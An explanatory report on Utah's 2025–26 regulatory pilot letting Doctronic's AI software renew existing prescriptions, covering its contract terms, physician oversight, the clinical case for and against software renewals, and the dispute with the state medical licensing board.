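# Limiting an AI prescriber to 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of existing drugs

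## The refill-only rule and the prescribing terms behind it

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let Doctronic's software renew prescriptions. Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time if a licensed clinician has already prescribed that drug to the patient. It may not start a drug or alter a treatment. State officials announced the program on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describing it as the first state-approved program of its kind in the country. The department's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises it.

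A Utah resident who wants a renewal goes to a website, proves their identity and answers the chatbot's questions about the prescription and their medical history. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), it refers the patient to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. In the pilot's first phase, a physician also approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.

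### How a prescription works

A prescription is a clinician's order to a pharmacist. State law determines who may write one. Physicians may do so in every state, and nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a few other professionals may do so to varying degrees. The clinician specifies the drug and its strength, the dose, the route (such as by mouth), the schedule, the quantity to dispense and the number of refills.

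A clinician might prescribe lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, as one 10 mg tablet by mouth once a day, dispensed 30 at a time with five refills. The 30 tablets last 30 days, a figure pharmacists call the days' supply. The first dispensing and the five refills together cover 180 days. If the clinician had prescribed two tablets a day, the same 30 tablets would be a 15-day supply.

Strictly, a refill is one of those five further dispensings. The clinician has already authorized it, so the patient only has to ask the pharmacy. After the fifth refill, or once the prescription passes the age limit in state law (commonly a year), the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorization to keep supplying the same drug at the same dose and schedule.

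Renewing a prescription is a form of prescribing. The Stanford health-law professor Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that only licensed prescribers can do it, and pharmacists generally do not qualify. Renewal requests therefore go back to the clinic, where handling them is unpaid work. In its application to the state, Doctronic described patients who ask for a refill at the pharmacy without realizing that the prescription has expired, so the pharmacist must contact the prescriber's office.

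Utah law allows a pharmacist to dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization if the patient is currently using the drug, the pharmacy has it on file, and it is not a controlled substance (a drug, such as an opioid, that is legally restricted because it can be abused). The pharmacist may give 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites this rule as a precedent for renewing prescriptions based on pharmacy records alone, but concedes that the comparison is incomplete because a local pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them.

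Initiation means starting a drug that the patient is not taking. A treatment change is any alteration of the drug, dose, frequency, route or planned duration, including stopping the drug. Doubling the lisinopril dose from 10 mg to 20 mg is a treatment change, even though the drug stays the same. Replacing lisinopril with losartan, another blood-pressure drug, is both a treatment change and an initiation.

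Officials, companies and reporters often call a renewal a refill, and Doctronic's application does the same. Utah's "refill-only" rule is strictly a renewal-only rule, because the software has no role in the fills that an original prescription already allows.

### The wording of the rule

The rule binds Doctronic through a contract with the AI office and the Division of Professional Licensing, the state agency that licenses doctors and pharmacists. Zach Boyd, the office's director, and Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's chief executive, signed on 23 October 2025, and the last signature followed a day later. The text published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Schedule A contains the legal relief, Schedule B is Doctronic's own application, which the contract makes binding, and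 Schedule C lists the drugs. The limit on renewals is in Schedule B, so Doctronic proposed the restriction itself.

The rule limits the system to requests for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a "licensed healthcare provider" has previously prescribed. It caps the number of renewals for each drug according to "the accepted standard of care" and rules out "new prescriptions or modification of prior treatment plans".

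Each supply has an exact length, but the number a patient may receive in a row is unspecified. A later passage of Schedule B allows only a limited number before the patient must see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by telehealth, but again gives no figure. Four 90-day renewals would last almost a year, and the general rule does not settle whether Doctronic may issue four. The visit matters for more than the drug being renewed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians now use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems.

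The rule doesn't define "modification" either, but state officials have since partly clarified the term. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division, wrote to members of the state's Medical Licensing Board who wanted the pilot suspended. Their letter, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), restates the limit, describing the system as "strictly prohibited" from modifying treatment plans or initiating prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is more specific, stating that only a licensed physician may write a new prescription or change the dose or how often the patient takes the drug.

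The FAQ also, perhaps by accident, allows the software to renew only prescriptions from a licensed physician, whereas the contract accepts those from any licensed healthcare provider. A nurse practitioner's prescription for lisinopril would qualify under the contract but not under the FAQ. The contract is binding, so its broader rule should govern, but a patient who reads only the FAQ would think the software couldn't renew that prescription.

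Doctronic argued in its application that routine renewal "on a limited basis" is a lower-risk encounter and deserves lighter regulation.

### The state rules that go unenforced

Utah calls such a contract a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Legislature created the AI office in 2024 and gave it power to relax existing rules for a particular product, for a limited time and under supervision. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement. The office cannot rewrite a rule, which still applies to everyone else while the state gathers evidence on whether to change it.

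Doctronic needed the relief because the law reserves prescribing to licensed professionals. Most state medical and pharmacy acts assume those professionals are human, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note from the law firm Quarles. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* lists professional licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing among the areas of law where Utah is making exceptions.

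Schedule A gives these exceptions their legal form:

- Doctronic's software may authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription to a Utah-licensed pharmacist.
- The licensing division will not act against that use of the software as "unlawful conduct", the statutory category that includes practicing a licensed profession without a license.
- The division will not enforce specified telehealth provisions, so long as the software meets the duties of a telehealth provider in an adapted form. Following the question-and-answer routine in Schedule B, for example, counts as taking the patient's history. Doctronic need not create and keep the medical records that the telehealth statute otherwise requires.
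- The division will not discipline a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber.

The relief is deliberately narrow. The promise on unlawful conduct applies "solely" to renewals as Schedule B's project overview describes them, and only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. A separate paragraph excludes everything else the company offers, such as its $39 video visits. If the software started a patient on a cholesterol drug, no clause would cover that act, and the division could treat it like any other unlicensed prescribing. Doctronic's legal protection therefore ends where the software's permitted task ends, which gives the company a much better reason to stay within that limit than a promise in a safety policy would.

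Boyd may amend Schedule B in writing after consulting the licensing division. On a plain reading, he could use this power to widen the renewal rule without a vote of the Legislature. The changes the office has reported so far affect the drug list and the conditions for relaxing physician review, but do not lift the ban on starting drugs or altering treatment.

The state's forbearance covers only its own administrative enforcement and does not affect private lawsuits or federal law. Section 4 of the contract preserves every remedy an injured patient has against Doctronic. The agreement lasts 12 months, and Doctronic must apply if it wants an extension. Either the office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

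### The named prescriber

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ, every prescription goes out under the license and National Provider Identifier (a clinician's national registration number) of a physician, who is the "prescriber of record". That physician approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set" for the AI system. Doctronic must also mark each renewal as coming from an AI system, so the pharmacist sees both the physician's name and the AI label.

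The Utah Department of Commerce gave a rather different account in its January announcement, calling the system autonomous and describing Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". Both accounts can be true for a while, because physician review tapers off by design. Under the original terms, a physician checks each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the physician checks afterwards. After that, physicians routinely review only a monthly sample of 5–10%, so most orders would bear the name of a physician who had never seen them.

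Schedule A covers that physician. The licensing division will not enforce the unlawful-conduct rules or seven statutory sections on unprofessional conduct against a provider who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. The clause names no individual, and any provider whom Doctronic employs or contracts with can fill the role.

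This is hard to reconcile with another FAQ answer, in which the office assures patients that licensed professionals are responsible for what the tool does and that their licensing standards are "untouched". The division has agreed not to enforce several of those standards against a physician who contributes only a name. That leaves civil liability, for which the office requires participating companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves.

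Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. It reasoned that Doctronic, through its AI and with physicians reviewing the first phase, was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes ordinary practitioners to malpractice claims.

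The name on the order gives the pharmacist a licensed practitioner's prescription to fill and gives a regulator or court a place to start, but it is poor evidence that a human made the decision. It will be even poorer evidence if the pilot reaches the sampling stage. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that the country had crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license". Utah's officials reject that description, and legally they have a point, because Doctronic holds only a promise of non-enforcement for one task, not a license.

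### Legion Health and August AI

Utah has two other renewal pilots, run by Legion Health and August AI. Legion Health is a psychiatry clinic whose software renews a short list of maintenance drugs, mainly antidepressants, under a mid-March 2026 agreement. The FAQ names all three companies and limits each system to renewing existing prescriptions.

Legion's terms are more specific than Doctronic's. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), Legion's chatbot cannot diagnose, start treatment, change doses or switch medications. Doctronic's three sentences do not mention diagnosis, and they cover dose changes and medication switches only through the general phrase about modifying treatment plans. Legion also requires patients to be physically in Utah when they use the service, while Schedule A of the Doctronic contract requires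 only Utah residency.

In its summary of the Legion pilot agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists new prescriptions and dose changes among the things the AI cannot do. The office's later page, *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, repeats these restrictions and describes the service as one for stable patients. Neither account gives a length of supply, so Doctronic's 30, 60 and 90 days may not apply to Legion. The evidence of a limit on August AI is thinner because it comes from general answers in the FAQ.

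The limit applies to these renewal agreements, not to every medical AI that Utah has approved. Under a separate type of agreement, the state lets Nolla Health's software diagnose mild acne and start patients on creams from an approved list.

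## Why continuing a drug is thought safer than starting one

Utah's renewal-only rule rests on a common medical intuition that a drug a patient has taken for two years is less likely to harm them than one they have never tried. Doctronic relied on this intuition when it called routine renewal a lower-risk encounter. Several claims support it. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it without serious trouble. A renewal requires less information than a first prescription and leaves the software so few options that its mistakes should be limited and easy to find. A patient who can't get a renewal may also be harmed by going without the drug.

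Each claim is true of some drugs but not others. Nearly all are true for an otherwise healthy 50-year-old who takes lisinopril, but several are false for an 80-year-old who takes a blood thinner.

### What the first clinician has already decided

Before starting someone on lisinopril, a clinician has to confirm that the patient's blood pressure is persistently high, look for a cause, check the kidneys and choose among several families of drugs. The clinician also has to ask about pregnancy, because lisinopril can injure a fetus. Whoever renews the prescription already has the results of that work. Diagnosis often depends on examining the patient, which a text chatbot cannot do, so limiting the software to renewals leaves a human to do the part of prescribing it is worst equipped for.

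However, a renewal can be wrong even if the original prescription was right. In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed changes that may have occurred since the drug was prescribed. The patient may have become pregnant or developed chronic kidney disease. Someone taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, in which antidepressants can trigger mania. A hospital may have stopped or replaced the drug while the old prescription still looks active in pharmacy data.

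The original prescriber may also not have intended the patient to stay on the drug. Doctors often prescribe prednisone, a steroid, as a short course with a gradually decreasing dose. The office now wants Doctronic to stop its software from renewing such courses on its own.

Sometimes the original prescription was a mistake, and a renewal repeats it. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy*, a review by Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman, describes a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that included trials of drugs to suppress irregular heart rhythms. Patients who took those drugs faithfully had 2.9 times the odds of dying compared with patients who did not. The confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 8.11, so the increase could be slight or very large. In a study of tolbutamide, an old diabetes drug, 17.2% of the patients who consistently received it died, against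 7.7% of those who consistently received a placebo. The researchers had not designed that study to compare deaths, which weakens the result. Fugh-Berman is a paid expert witness for plaintiffs in lawsuits over drug marketing, and the review is openly skeptical of campaigns to get patients to take more of their pills.

Even so, doctors once prescribed both kinds of drug widely, and renewing those prescriptions would have prolonged the harm. The review also cites an estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US label) or leaving the market within 20 years of launch. Half of the withdrawals come in the first two years. The argument from prior judgment is therefore much stronger for an old generic such as lisinopril than for a drug that came out last year. A renewal system has to keep up with new information about the drug as well as the patient.

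### When side effects appear

Many drug reactions occur early in treatment. Allergic reactions usually appear within days or weeks. Blood-pressure drugs are most likely to make a patient faint after the first dose or a dose increase. US labels for antidepressants tell clinicians to watch for suicidal thoughts during the first few months and whenever the dose changes. A patient who has taken the same dose for two years has passed those periods, but a higher dose could expose them to the same dangers again. Utah therefore has a good pharmacological reason to treat a dose change like a new prescription.

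Selection also makes a drug look safer in long-term users. Suppose 100 people start a drug, and ten of them react badly in the first month and quit. The other 90 will probably have fewer reactions after that than the original 100 did, even though the drug is no safer. Epidemiologists call this the depletion of susceptibles. It protects a renewal service, because most of the people who react badly never ask for a renewal. But it also means Utah could learn little from a clean record on renewals about how the same software would do with new patients.

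Other harms build up or never go away. Long-term prednisone thins the bones and suppresses the adrenal glands, so a patient who has taken it for a year may be in more danger than one who has taken it for a week. Apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, can cause bleeding at any time. Even if a patient has taken apixaban for five years without bleeding, the same dose can now leave more of the drug in the blood, because the kidneys remove part of each dose and kidney function tends to decline with age. Doctors have to reduce or stop metformin, the most common diabetes drug, when the kidneys deteriorate far enough. Lisinopril can raise potassium to dangerous levels in a patient with failing kidneys, and it occasionally causes severe swelling of the face and throat after years of use without problems.

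The claim about tolerance also assumes that the patient took the drug. Scialli and colleagues report a study that tested British and Czech patients' blood and urine for blood-pressure drugs. At least one prescribed drug was missing in 42% of the British patients and 31.5% of the Czech patients. The tests detected none of the prescribed drugs in 14.5% of the British patients and 12% of the Czech patients. Pharmacy records could still have shown that all of these patients filled their prescriptions on time.

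Interruptions cause a related problem, because renewing a drug after a gap can be medically closer to starting it than continuing it. Among patients at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, 84% were still receiving statins (cholesterol drugs) a year after the first prescription, but only 43% had received them continuously. Restarting a statin after a gap is usually harmless, but lamotrigine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, can cause a dangerous rash if the dose rises too fast. A patient who has missed it for several days or more may therefore have to begin again at a low dose.

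Continued use also doesn't mean that the patient feels well. The same review describes a survey in which 86% of people taking antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia reported at least one side effect. A long series of fills is weak evidence that a patient tolerates a drug unless someone also asks how they are doing.

### Fewer questions and fewer possible answers

Renewing a drug requires fewer checks than starting one, because a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and compared the possible treatments. The prescriber mainly has to find out what has changed since then. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Doctronic's software must verify the medication, screen for new side effects, check for drug interactions, confirm allergies and evaluate whether the drug still works.

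Renewing a drug raises fewer questions than starting one, but software may still be unable to answer them. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that a patient's history over time is most informative in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals treat. Whether a dose is still right may depend on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood. The office acknowledges that neither a pharmacy record nor a single conversation with the software reliably captures those changes. An emergency doctor may also lack the patient's records, but can at least examine the patient.

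The claim about limited options is sounder. For each request, Doctronic's software can only renew the drug or hand the case to a physician. If it could start drugs, it would have to choose from a list of about 190, or from about 570 combinations of drug and dose if each drug had three doses.

An AI that only renews drugs can err by renewing a drug it should have questioned or by escalating a request it could safely have renewed. An unnecessary escalation mostly wastes time, so the system can be designed to escalate more often in order to make fewer dangerous renewals. Renewals are also easier to review, because a physician can judge one with a yes or a no. First prescriptions are harder to judge because two good doctors might start the same patient on different blood-pressure drugs, and their disagreement wouldn't show that either had made a mistake.

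However, allowing the software fewer actions does not limit how severe the harm can be. Ninety more days of apixaban could kill a patient with a slow internal bleed. Auditing can also miss errors. If an abnormal kidney test is in a hospital file that neither the software nor the reviewing physician has seen, both may wrongly approve the renewal. That error would be counted as a success in measuring concordance, the share of cases in which they reach the same decision.

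### The harm of going without

A rule that made renewals harder could also harm patients, because some would run out of drugs they need. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that any safety analysis must weigh this harm. To show its scale, the May memorandum associates not taking drugs as prescribed (non-adherence) with about 125,000 US deaths and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending each year.

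The memorandum attributes both figures to a review by Iuga and McGuire (2014), *Adherence and health care costs*. The review contains the spending estimate but gives no number of deaths.

Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that sells tools to improve adherence, had already looked for the source of the 125,000. She describes the search in KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022). She followed citations from paper to paper, and the earliest source she could find was a national report on deaths from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which did not mention non-adherence. Firlik had expected this because the report is based on death certificates, where non-adherence can't be listed as a cause of death. She still used the number in her company's pitch to investors because competitors and respected journals were using it,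 but later dropped it.

Pharmacy Times' *Does taking prescription medication as prescribed make a difference* instead credits the estimate to the National Consumers League, an advocacy group. Some articles apply the number to all diseases and others to heart disease alone. The estimate was still circulating when *The silent epidemic of non-adherence* reported on a 2024 congress about non-adherence. The spending figure also deserves some suspicion. Pharmacy Times' *What is the true cost of medication nonadherence* says that companies with a stake in adherence especially favor the $300 billion version, and that a 2012 review behind it had not analyzed the cost itself.

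The true number of deaths may still be large. Firlik suspects that 125,000 is too low, particularly if it should include deaths to which missed drugs only contributed. But Utah cannot treat that figure as a measurement. *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States*, a modeling study, attributed 37,000 deaths a year from coronary heart disease, about 8% of all coronary deaths, to poor adherence with drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. That estimate is based on the assumption that half of patients adhere poorly, which readers can at least dispute. An opinion article from National Jewish Health, a Denver hospital, put premature deaths from untaken blood-pressure drugs at 89,000 a year. These estimates cover different diseases, so they cannot confirm one another or be added into a total.

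All such estimates face the problem that people who take their pills differ in other ways from people who don't. *Adherence with Drug Therapy in Pregnancy* cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies in which good adherence was associated with 44% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.56). Scialli and colleagues report that in eight placebo-controlled trials, patients who took the placebo faithfully also had 44% lower mortality than those who took it carelessly. The placebo cannot have saved that many lives, but people who take pills faithfully probably also eat better, exercise more and drink less.

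Researchers call this the healthy-adherer effect. It first appeared in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate. The drug did no better than placebo, but in both groups the patients who took their assigned treatment faithfully survived longer than those who did not. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* describes a similar pattern in a later aspirin trial, where 10.9% of the aspirin group and 9.7% of the placebo group died.

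Experiments that remove an obstacle to treatment give a better idea of what Utah might gain. Iuga and McGuire describe one in which Choudhry and colleagues gave patients full drug coverage after a heart attack. Adherence rose by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the rate of later heart attacks and strokes improved somewhat. So better access can help, but even free drugs changed behavior only modestly.

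A quick renewal addresses an even smaller part of the problem. In a survey of 10,000 patients that Iuga and McGuire cite, 24% blamed missed medication on forgetting, 20% on side effects, 17% on cost and 14% on doubts that the drug would do much. *Cost-Related Nonadherence and Mortality in Patients With Chronic Disease* (Van Alsten and Harris, 2020) found in national survey data that about 15% of Americans with diabetes, heart disease or high blood pressure reported missing or delaying drugs because of cost. *CDC Grand Rounds* (Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues, 2017) estimated that patients never fill about one in five new prescriptions, and those patients have no treatment to renew. Someone who stopped because of side effects may need a different drug, which the software cannot prescribe.

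The danger to a patient whose prescription has expired depends on the drug. A week without a statin probably does little harm. A few missed days of apixaban can allow a clot to form, and stopping an epilepsy drug suddenly can cause seizures. A patient who abruptly stops long-term prednisone may go into adrenal crisis, a potentially fatal lack of the hormones the drug has been replacing.

Many Utah residents could also plausibly have a lapse in treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites a 2023 estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary-care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The pilot is meant to cut that wait to minutes, but it should be compared with the next-best way to get the drug, which may be a message to the clinic or one of Doctronic's own video visits. If the patient could have got the renewal that way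 on the same day, the software has saved some trouble and money but prevented little harm.

The pilot has also been promoted with the figure that renewals make up about 80% of "medication activity". The May memorandum argues for the pilot at length but omits this figure. It is hard to test because "medication activity" has no standard meaning and may or may not include refills. The lisinopril patient who gets 30 tablets at a time with five refills collects 12 bottles in a typical year of treatment. Two of those require a new authorization, and the other ten, or 83%, are refills that the pharmacist can dispense without one. A figure near 80% could therefore consist mostly of work that needs no prescriber. Without a definition, it is almost useless for estimating how much work Doctronic could take over.

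### Nurses and pharmacists who already do this

In many clinics, a physician signs a standing protocol that allows a nurse or pharmacist to renew certain drugs if the patient meets set conditions, such as a visit within the past year and a recent kidney test. Anything outside the protocol goes back to the physician. Utah's rule for Doctronic has the same design, but a clinic nurse, unlike Doctronic, can normally open the patient's chart and ask a colleague who knows the patient.

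Emergency refills are a closer precedent for deciding with little information. Healthcare Ready, a nonprofit that works on medical supply in disasters, uses the term only for refills of drugs that the pharmacist judges essential to the patient's life or to continuing treatment. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *California Board of Pharmacy COVID-19 Waivers*, a California pharmacist may provide such a refill when the prescriber is unavailable and an interruption might significantly harm the patient. The pharmacist must then inform the prescriber.

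*Pharmacist Allowances for the Dispensing of Emergency or Continuation of Therapy* (DeRosa, Leung and colleagues, 2021) compares these laws across the states. Citing this review, Utah's AI office says most states allow such refills of non-controlled drugs for chronic conditions when the pharmacist has tried and failed to reach the prescriber. Only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict them to declared emergencies.

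Many of these provisions are called Kevin's Law, after Kevin Houdeshell, an Ohio man with diabetes who died in 2014 after he could not renew his insulin over a holiday. His case is a strong argument for letting someone other than the original prescriber continue a treatment, but a weaker one for Doctronic, which could not have renewed his insulin because its list excludes injectable drugs.

Utah's emergency rule lets a pharmacist match the last quantity dispensed, so a patient who last received 90 tablets of a once-daily drug could receive another 90. That 90-day supply is also the most that Doctronic's software can authorize at one time. However, the pharmacist is filling a gap until the prescriber takes over again, whereas patients can use Doctronic repeatedly.

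Other countries have gone further. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Canada let pharmacists prescribe some controlled drugs so that patients would not run out. Chang, Chaudhry and colleagues tracked prescribing in Ontario in *Impact of the COVID-19 Controlled Drugs and Substances Act exemption*. They found that pharmacists prescribed more of these drugs and kept doing so, while longer opioid prescriptions became less common and stayed that way through 2020. The Ontario data therefore do not support the worry that pharmacists would hand out long supplies of opioids. *Assessment of Pharmacists Prescribing Practices in Poland* (Zimmermann, Płaczek and colleagues, 2021) explains that pharmacists there have been able to prescribe in emergencies since 2002. A 2020 law extended that power to any situation in which the patient's health is at risk.

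These precedents show that regulators will accept a renewal from someone who did not make the diagnosis and cannot see the full record. They are poor evidence that such renewals are safe, because legal surveys and prescription counts don't measure how many patients were harmed.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board advises the Department of Commerce on licensing physicians, and its chair, Alan Smith, is a doctor and a pharmacist. It complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Its medical objection was that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and make sure that the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without this may remain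 on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

Replying for the Utah Department of Commerce the next day, Boyd and Steinagel refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still checking every renewal. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and said the board should have acted through a public meeting. They also said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that Boyd had explained the safeguards to the board in March. They did not dispute that renewals need an assessment. They said that the software's assessment "mirrors human clinical decision-making", that the software escalates anything complicated, and that a physician must still evaluate the patients at regular intervals.

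That last reason justifies only the current phase, because in the later phases most renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them. The claim that the software's assessment mirrors a doctor's is also too strong. A doctor who finds that a patient's blood pressure has fallen too low can halve the dose on the spot, whereas the software has to detect the problem and send the patient to someone else, who then has to act.

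The board overstated its case too. Taken literally, its sentence would make ordinary practice unacceptable. A doctor who writes a lisinopril prescription with five refills has decided that the patient can go 180 days without reassessment. Even if "refill" here means renewal, physicians don't always reassess. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes covering clinicians who approve queued requests after only a limited look at recent tests. The office admits that precise national data are lacking, and it cites a trade-magazine article about incompatible record systems, so its description is weak evidence. But if it is broadly right, the board was comparing the software with a level of care that many patients don't get.

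The board's argument is stronger if it claims that someone must reassess the patient often enough for the drug in question. Its warning about outdated treatment describes what researchers call therapeutic inertia, a failure to start, strengthen, reduce or stop treatment when the patient's condition calls for it. A renewal can never correct inertia, because the dose stays the same. It makes inertia worse if it lets the patient skip a visit at which a doctor would have changed the dose, but not if the request would otherwise have gone through the queue unread.

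Inertia can leave a patient on too much treatment as well as too little. Scialli and colleagues discuss ACCORD, a trial that randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard control of blood sugar. After an average of 3.5 years, the death rate was 22% higher in the intensive group (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). In a separate retrospective study, patients on insulin had the lowest mortality when HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was between 7.5% and 9%, above the American Diabetes Association's general target of below 7%. The retrospective study can't prove that the higher level made these patients live longer, but the randomized trial is stronger evidence that intensive treatment can do harm. A patient with excellent test results may be taking more medicine than is good for them, and a system that checks only whether the drug still works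 would renew it.

Drugs whose safe use depends on kidney function, or that patients may need to stop taking, support the board's concern more directly. Fifteen days after defending the pilot's safeguards, the AI office proposed to change them. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and related drugs from Doctronic's list. Patients on apixaban or rivaroxaban would need current laboratory results and a physician visit at about 90 days to reassess their kidney function and need for the drug. The same requirements would apply to clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots, which doctors often prescribe for a limited time after placing a stent. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb sodium and potassium levels, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

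These proposals call for laboratory monitoring of several drugs on Doctronic's list. That undercuts the office's argument, elsewhere in the same memorandum, that access to full health records would add only modest safety because the list already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

### How the argument changes with the drug

The case for renewal by software is strongest when past use predicts future safety, the patient can report most of the relevant changes, and the main aim is to avoid a short gap in treatment. The following examples assume a patient who has taken a stable dose for at least several months.

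| Drug | Does past use make the next supply safer? | What needs rechecking | Danger of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin | Largely | Muscle pain, liver disease, new interacting drugs, pregnancy | Low for a few days, higher over months and years |
| Lisinopril | Largely, while the kidneys stay healthy | Blood pressure, kidney function, potassium, pregnancy | Blood pressure rises again |
| SSRI antidepressant | Largely, once the early months have passed | Mood, suicidal thoughts, any new diagnosis of bipolar disorder | Withdrawal symptoms, later relapse |
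| Chlorthalidone | Partly | Blood pressure, sodium, potassium, kidney function | Blood pressure rises again |
| Apixaban or rivaroxaban | Partly, since bleeding remains possible and kidney function may decline | Bleeding, kidney function, planned surgery, continued need | Clots and stroke |
| Long-term prednisone | No, because harm accumulates | Blood sugar, bones, plan for reducing the dose | Adrenal crisis |
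| Flecainide | Only weakly, because new heart disease can make it dangerous | Heart disease, heart tracing, kidney function | The irregular rhythm may return |

Self-report is a better basis for renewing a statin than for renewing chlorthalidone. A patient taking a statin can tell a chatbot about muscle pain or pregnancy, but a patient taking chlorthalidone needs a blood test to know whether the drug has lowered their potassium.

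Apixaban and prednisone are the hardest cases, because renewing them without review and refusing to renew them can both be dangerous. Sending these patients to a physician is safe only if the physician responds before the tablets run out. A clinician might reasonably give a short supply while waiting for a kidney test, much as a pharmacist does with an emergency refill. The office proposes something similar for anticoagulants, with an initial 30-day supply followed by a physician visit at about day 90.

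## What counts as a renewal and what counts as a change

Utah's rule works only if the software, and anyone checking it, can tell a renewal from a change. The FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reserves new prescriptions and changes in dose or frequency for a physician, which covers a patient who wants to go from 10 mg of lisinopril to 20 mg. But the FAQ doesn't mention changes in the drug's form, its route, the condition it treats or how long the prescriber meant treatment to last. The Doctronic contract's ban on modifying treatment plans is broad enough to cover all of these, but it doesn't list them.

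Under a workable test, an order is a renewal if a patient who follows the new label exactly will take the same drug in the same way, for the same condition, as the last clinician planned and as the patient does now. If the order departs from the plan or from the patient's current use, a clinician needs to decide. For example, an order for 10 mg of lisinopril every morning is a renewal for someone who already takes that dose as prescribed. If the patient's doctor stopped the drug last month, the same order is not a renewal, even if the patient has kept taking tablets from an old bottle, because the plan is now to take none.

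### Every renewal is also a prescription

The ban on "new prescriptions" is confusing because a renewal is, in most respects, a new prescription. The federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets a pharmacist dispense a drug on a prescription, or refill an earlier one if its prescriber authorized the refill, either originally or by a later oral order. A patient's own doctor could therefore phone the pharmacy and add refills to the old lisinopril prescription. Doctronic's physician did not write that prescription, so an order under that physician's name looks more like a new one.

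Doctronic's application uses the phrase "a new refill prescription". This does not prove how a Utah court would classify a renewal order. But the only sensible reading of "no new prescriptions" is that the software may not start a treatment, because a ban on new legal orders would also prohibit the renewals that Schedule A allows.

The FAQ requires a new prescription or dose change to "come from" a licensed physician, which should similarly be read to mean that a physician must make the decision. Every order in the pilot goes out under a physician's name, so if the name were enough, even a doubled dose chosen by the AI would meet the requirement.

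### The fields of a prescription

Changing the active ingredient is always a treatment change. Replacing a brand with its generic version ordinarily isn't, because the ingredient, strength and form stay the same. Utah's insurance law makes a similar distinction. Under the Utah Code's *Health benefit plan procedures related to prescription drugs*, an insurer must give at least 30 days' notice before requiring a patient to switch from a drug whose prescription has been active with the plan for at least 180 days. The insurer doesn't have to give this notice if the switch is to a generic or a biosimilar (a close copy of a drug made in living cells).

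That law governs insurers, so it is only an analogy, but Doctronic's drug list leads to the same answer. The list uses generic names, so a patient who takes Lipitor qualifies under atorvastatin. It lists levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone, separately from "thyroid", a product made from animal glands. Swapping one for the other would be a treatment change, even though both treat an underactive thyroid.

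Strength is the amount of drug in each tablet, and dose is the amount the patient takes. One 20 mg tablet and two 10 mg tablets give the same dose, so switching between them changes the strength and the directions on the label but not the treatment.

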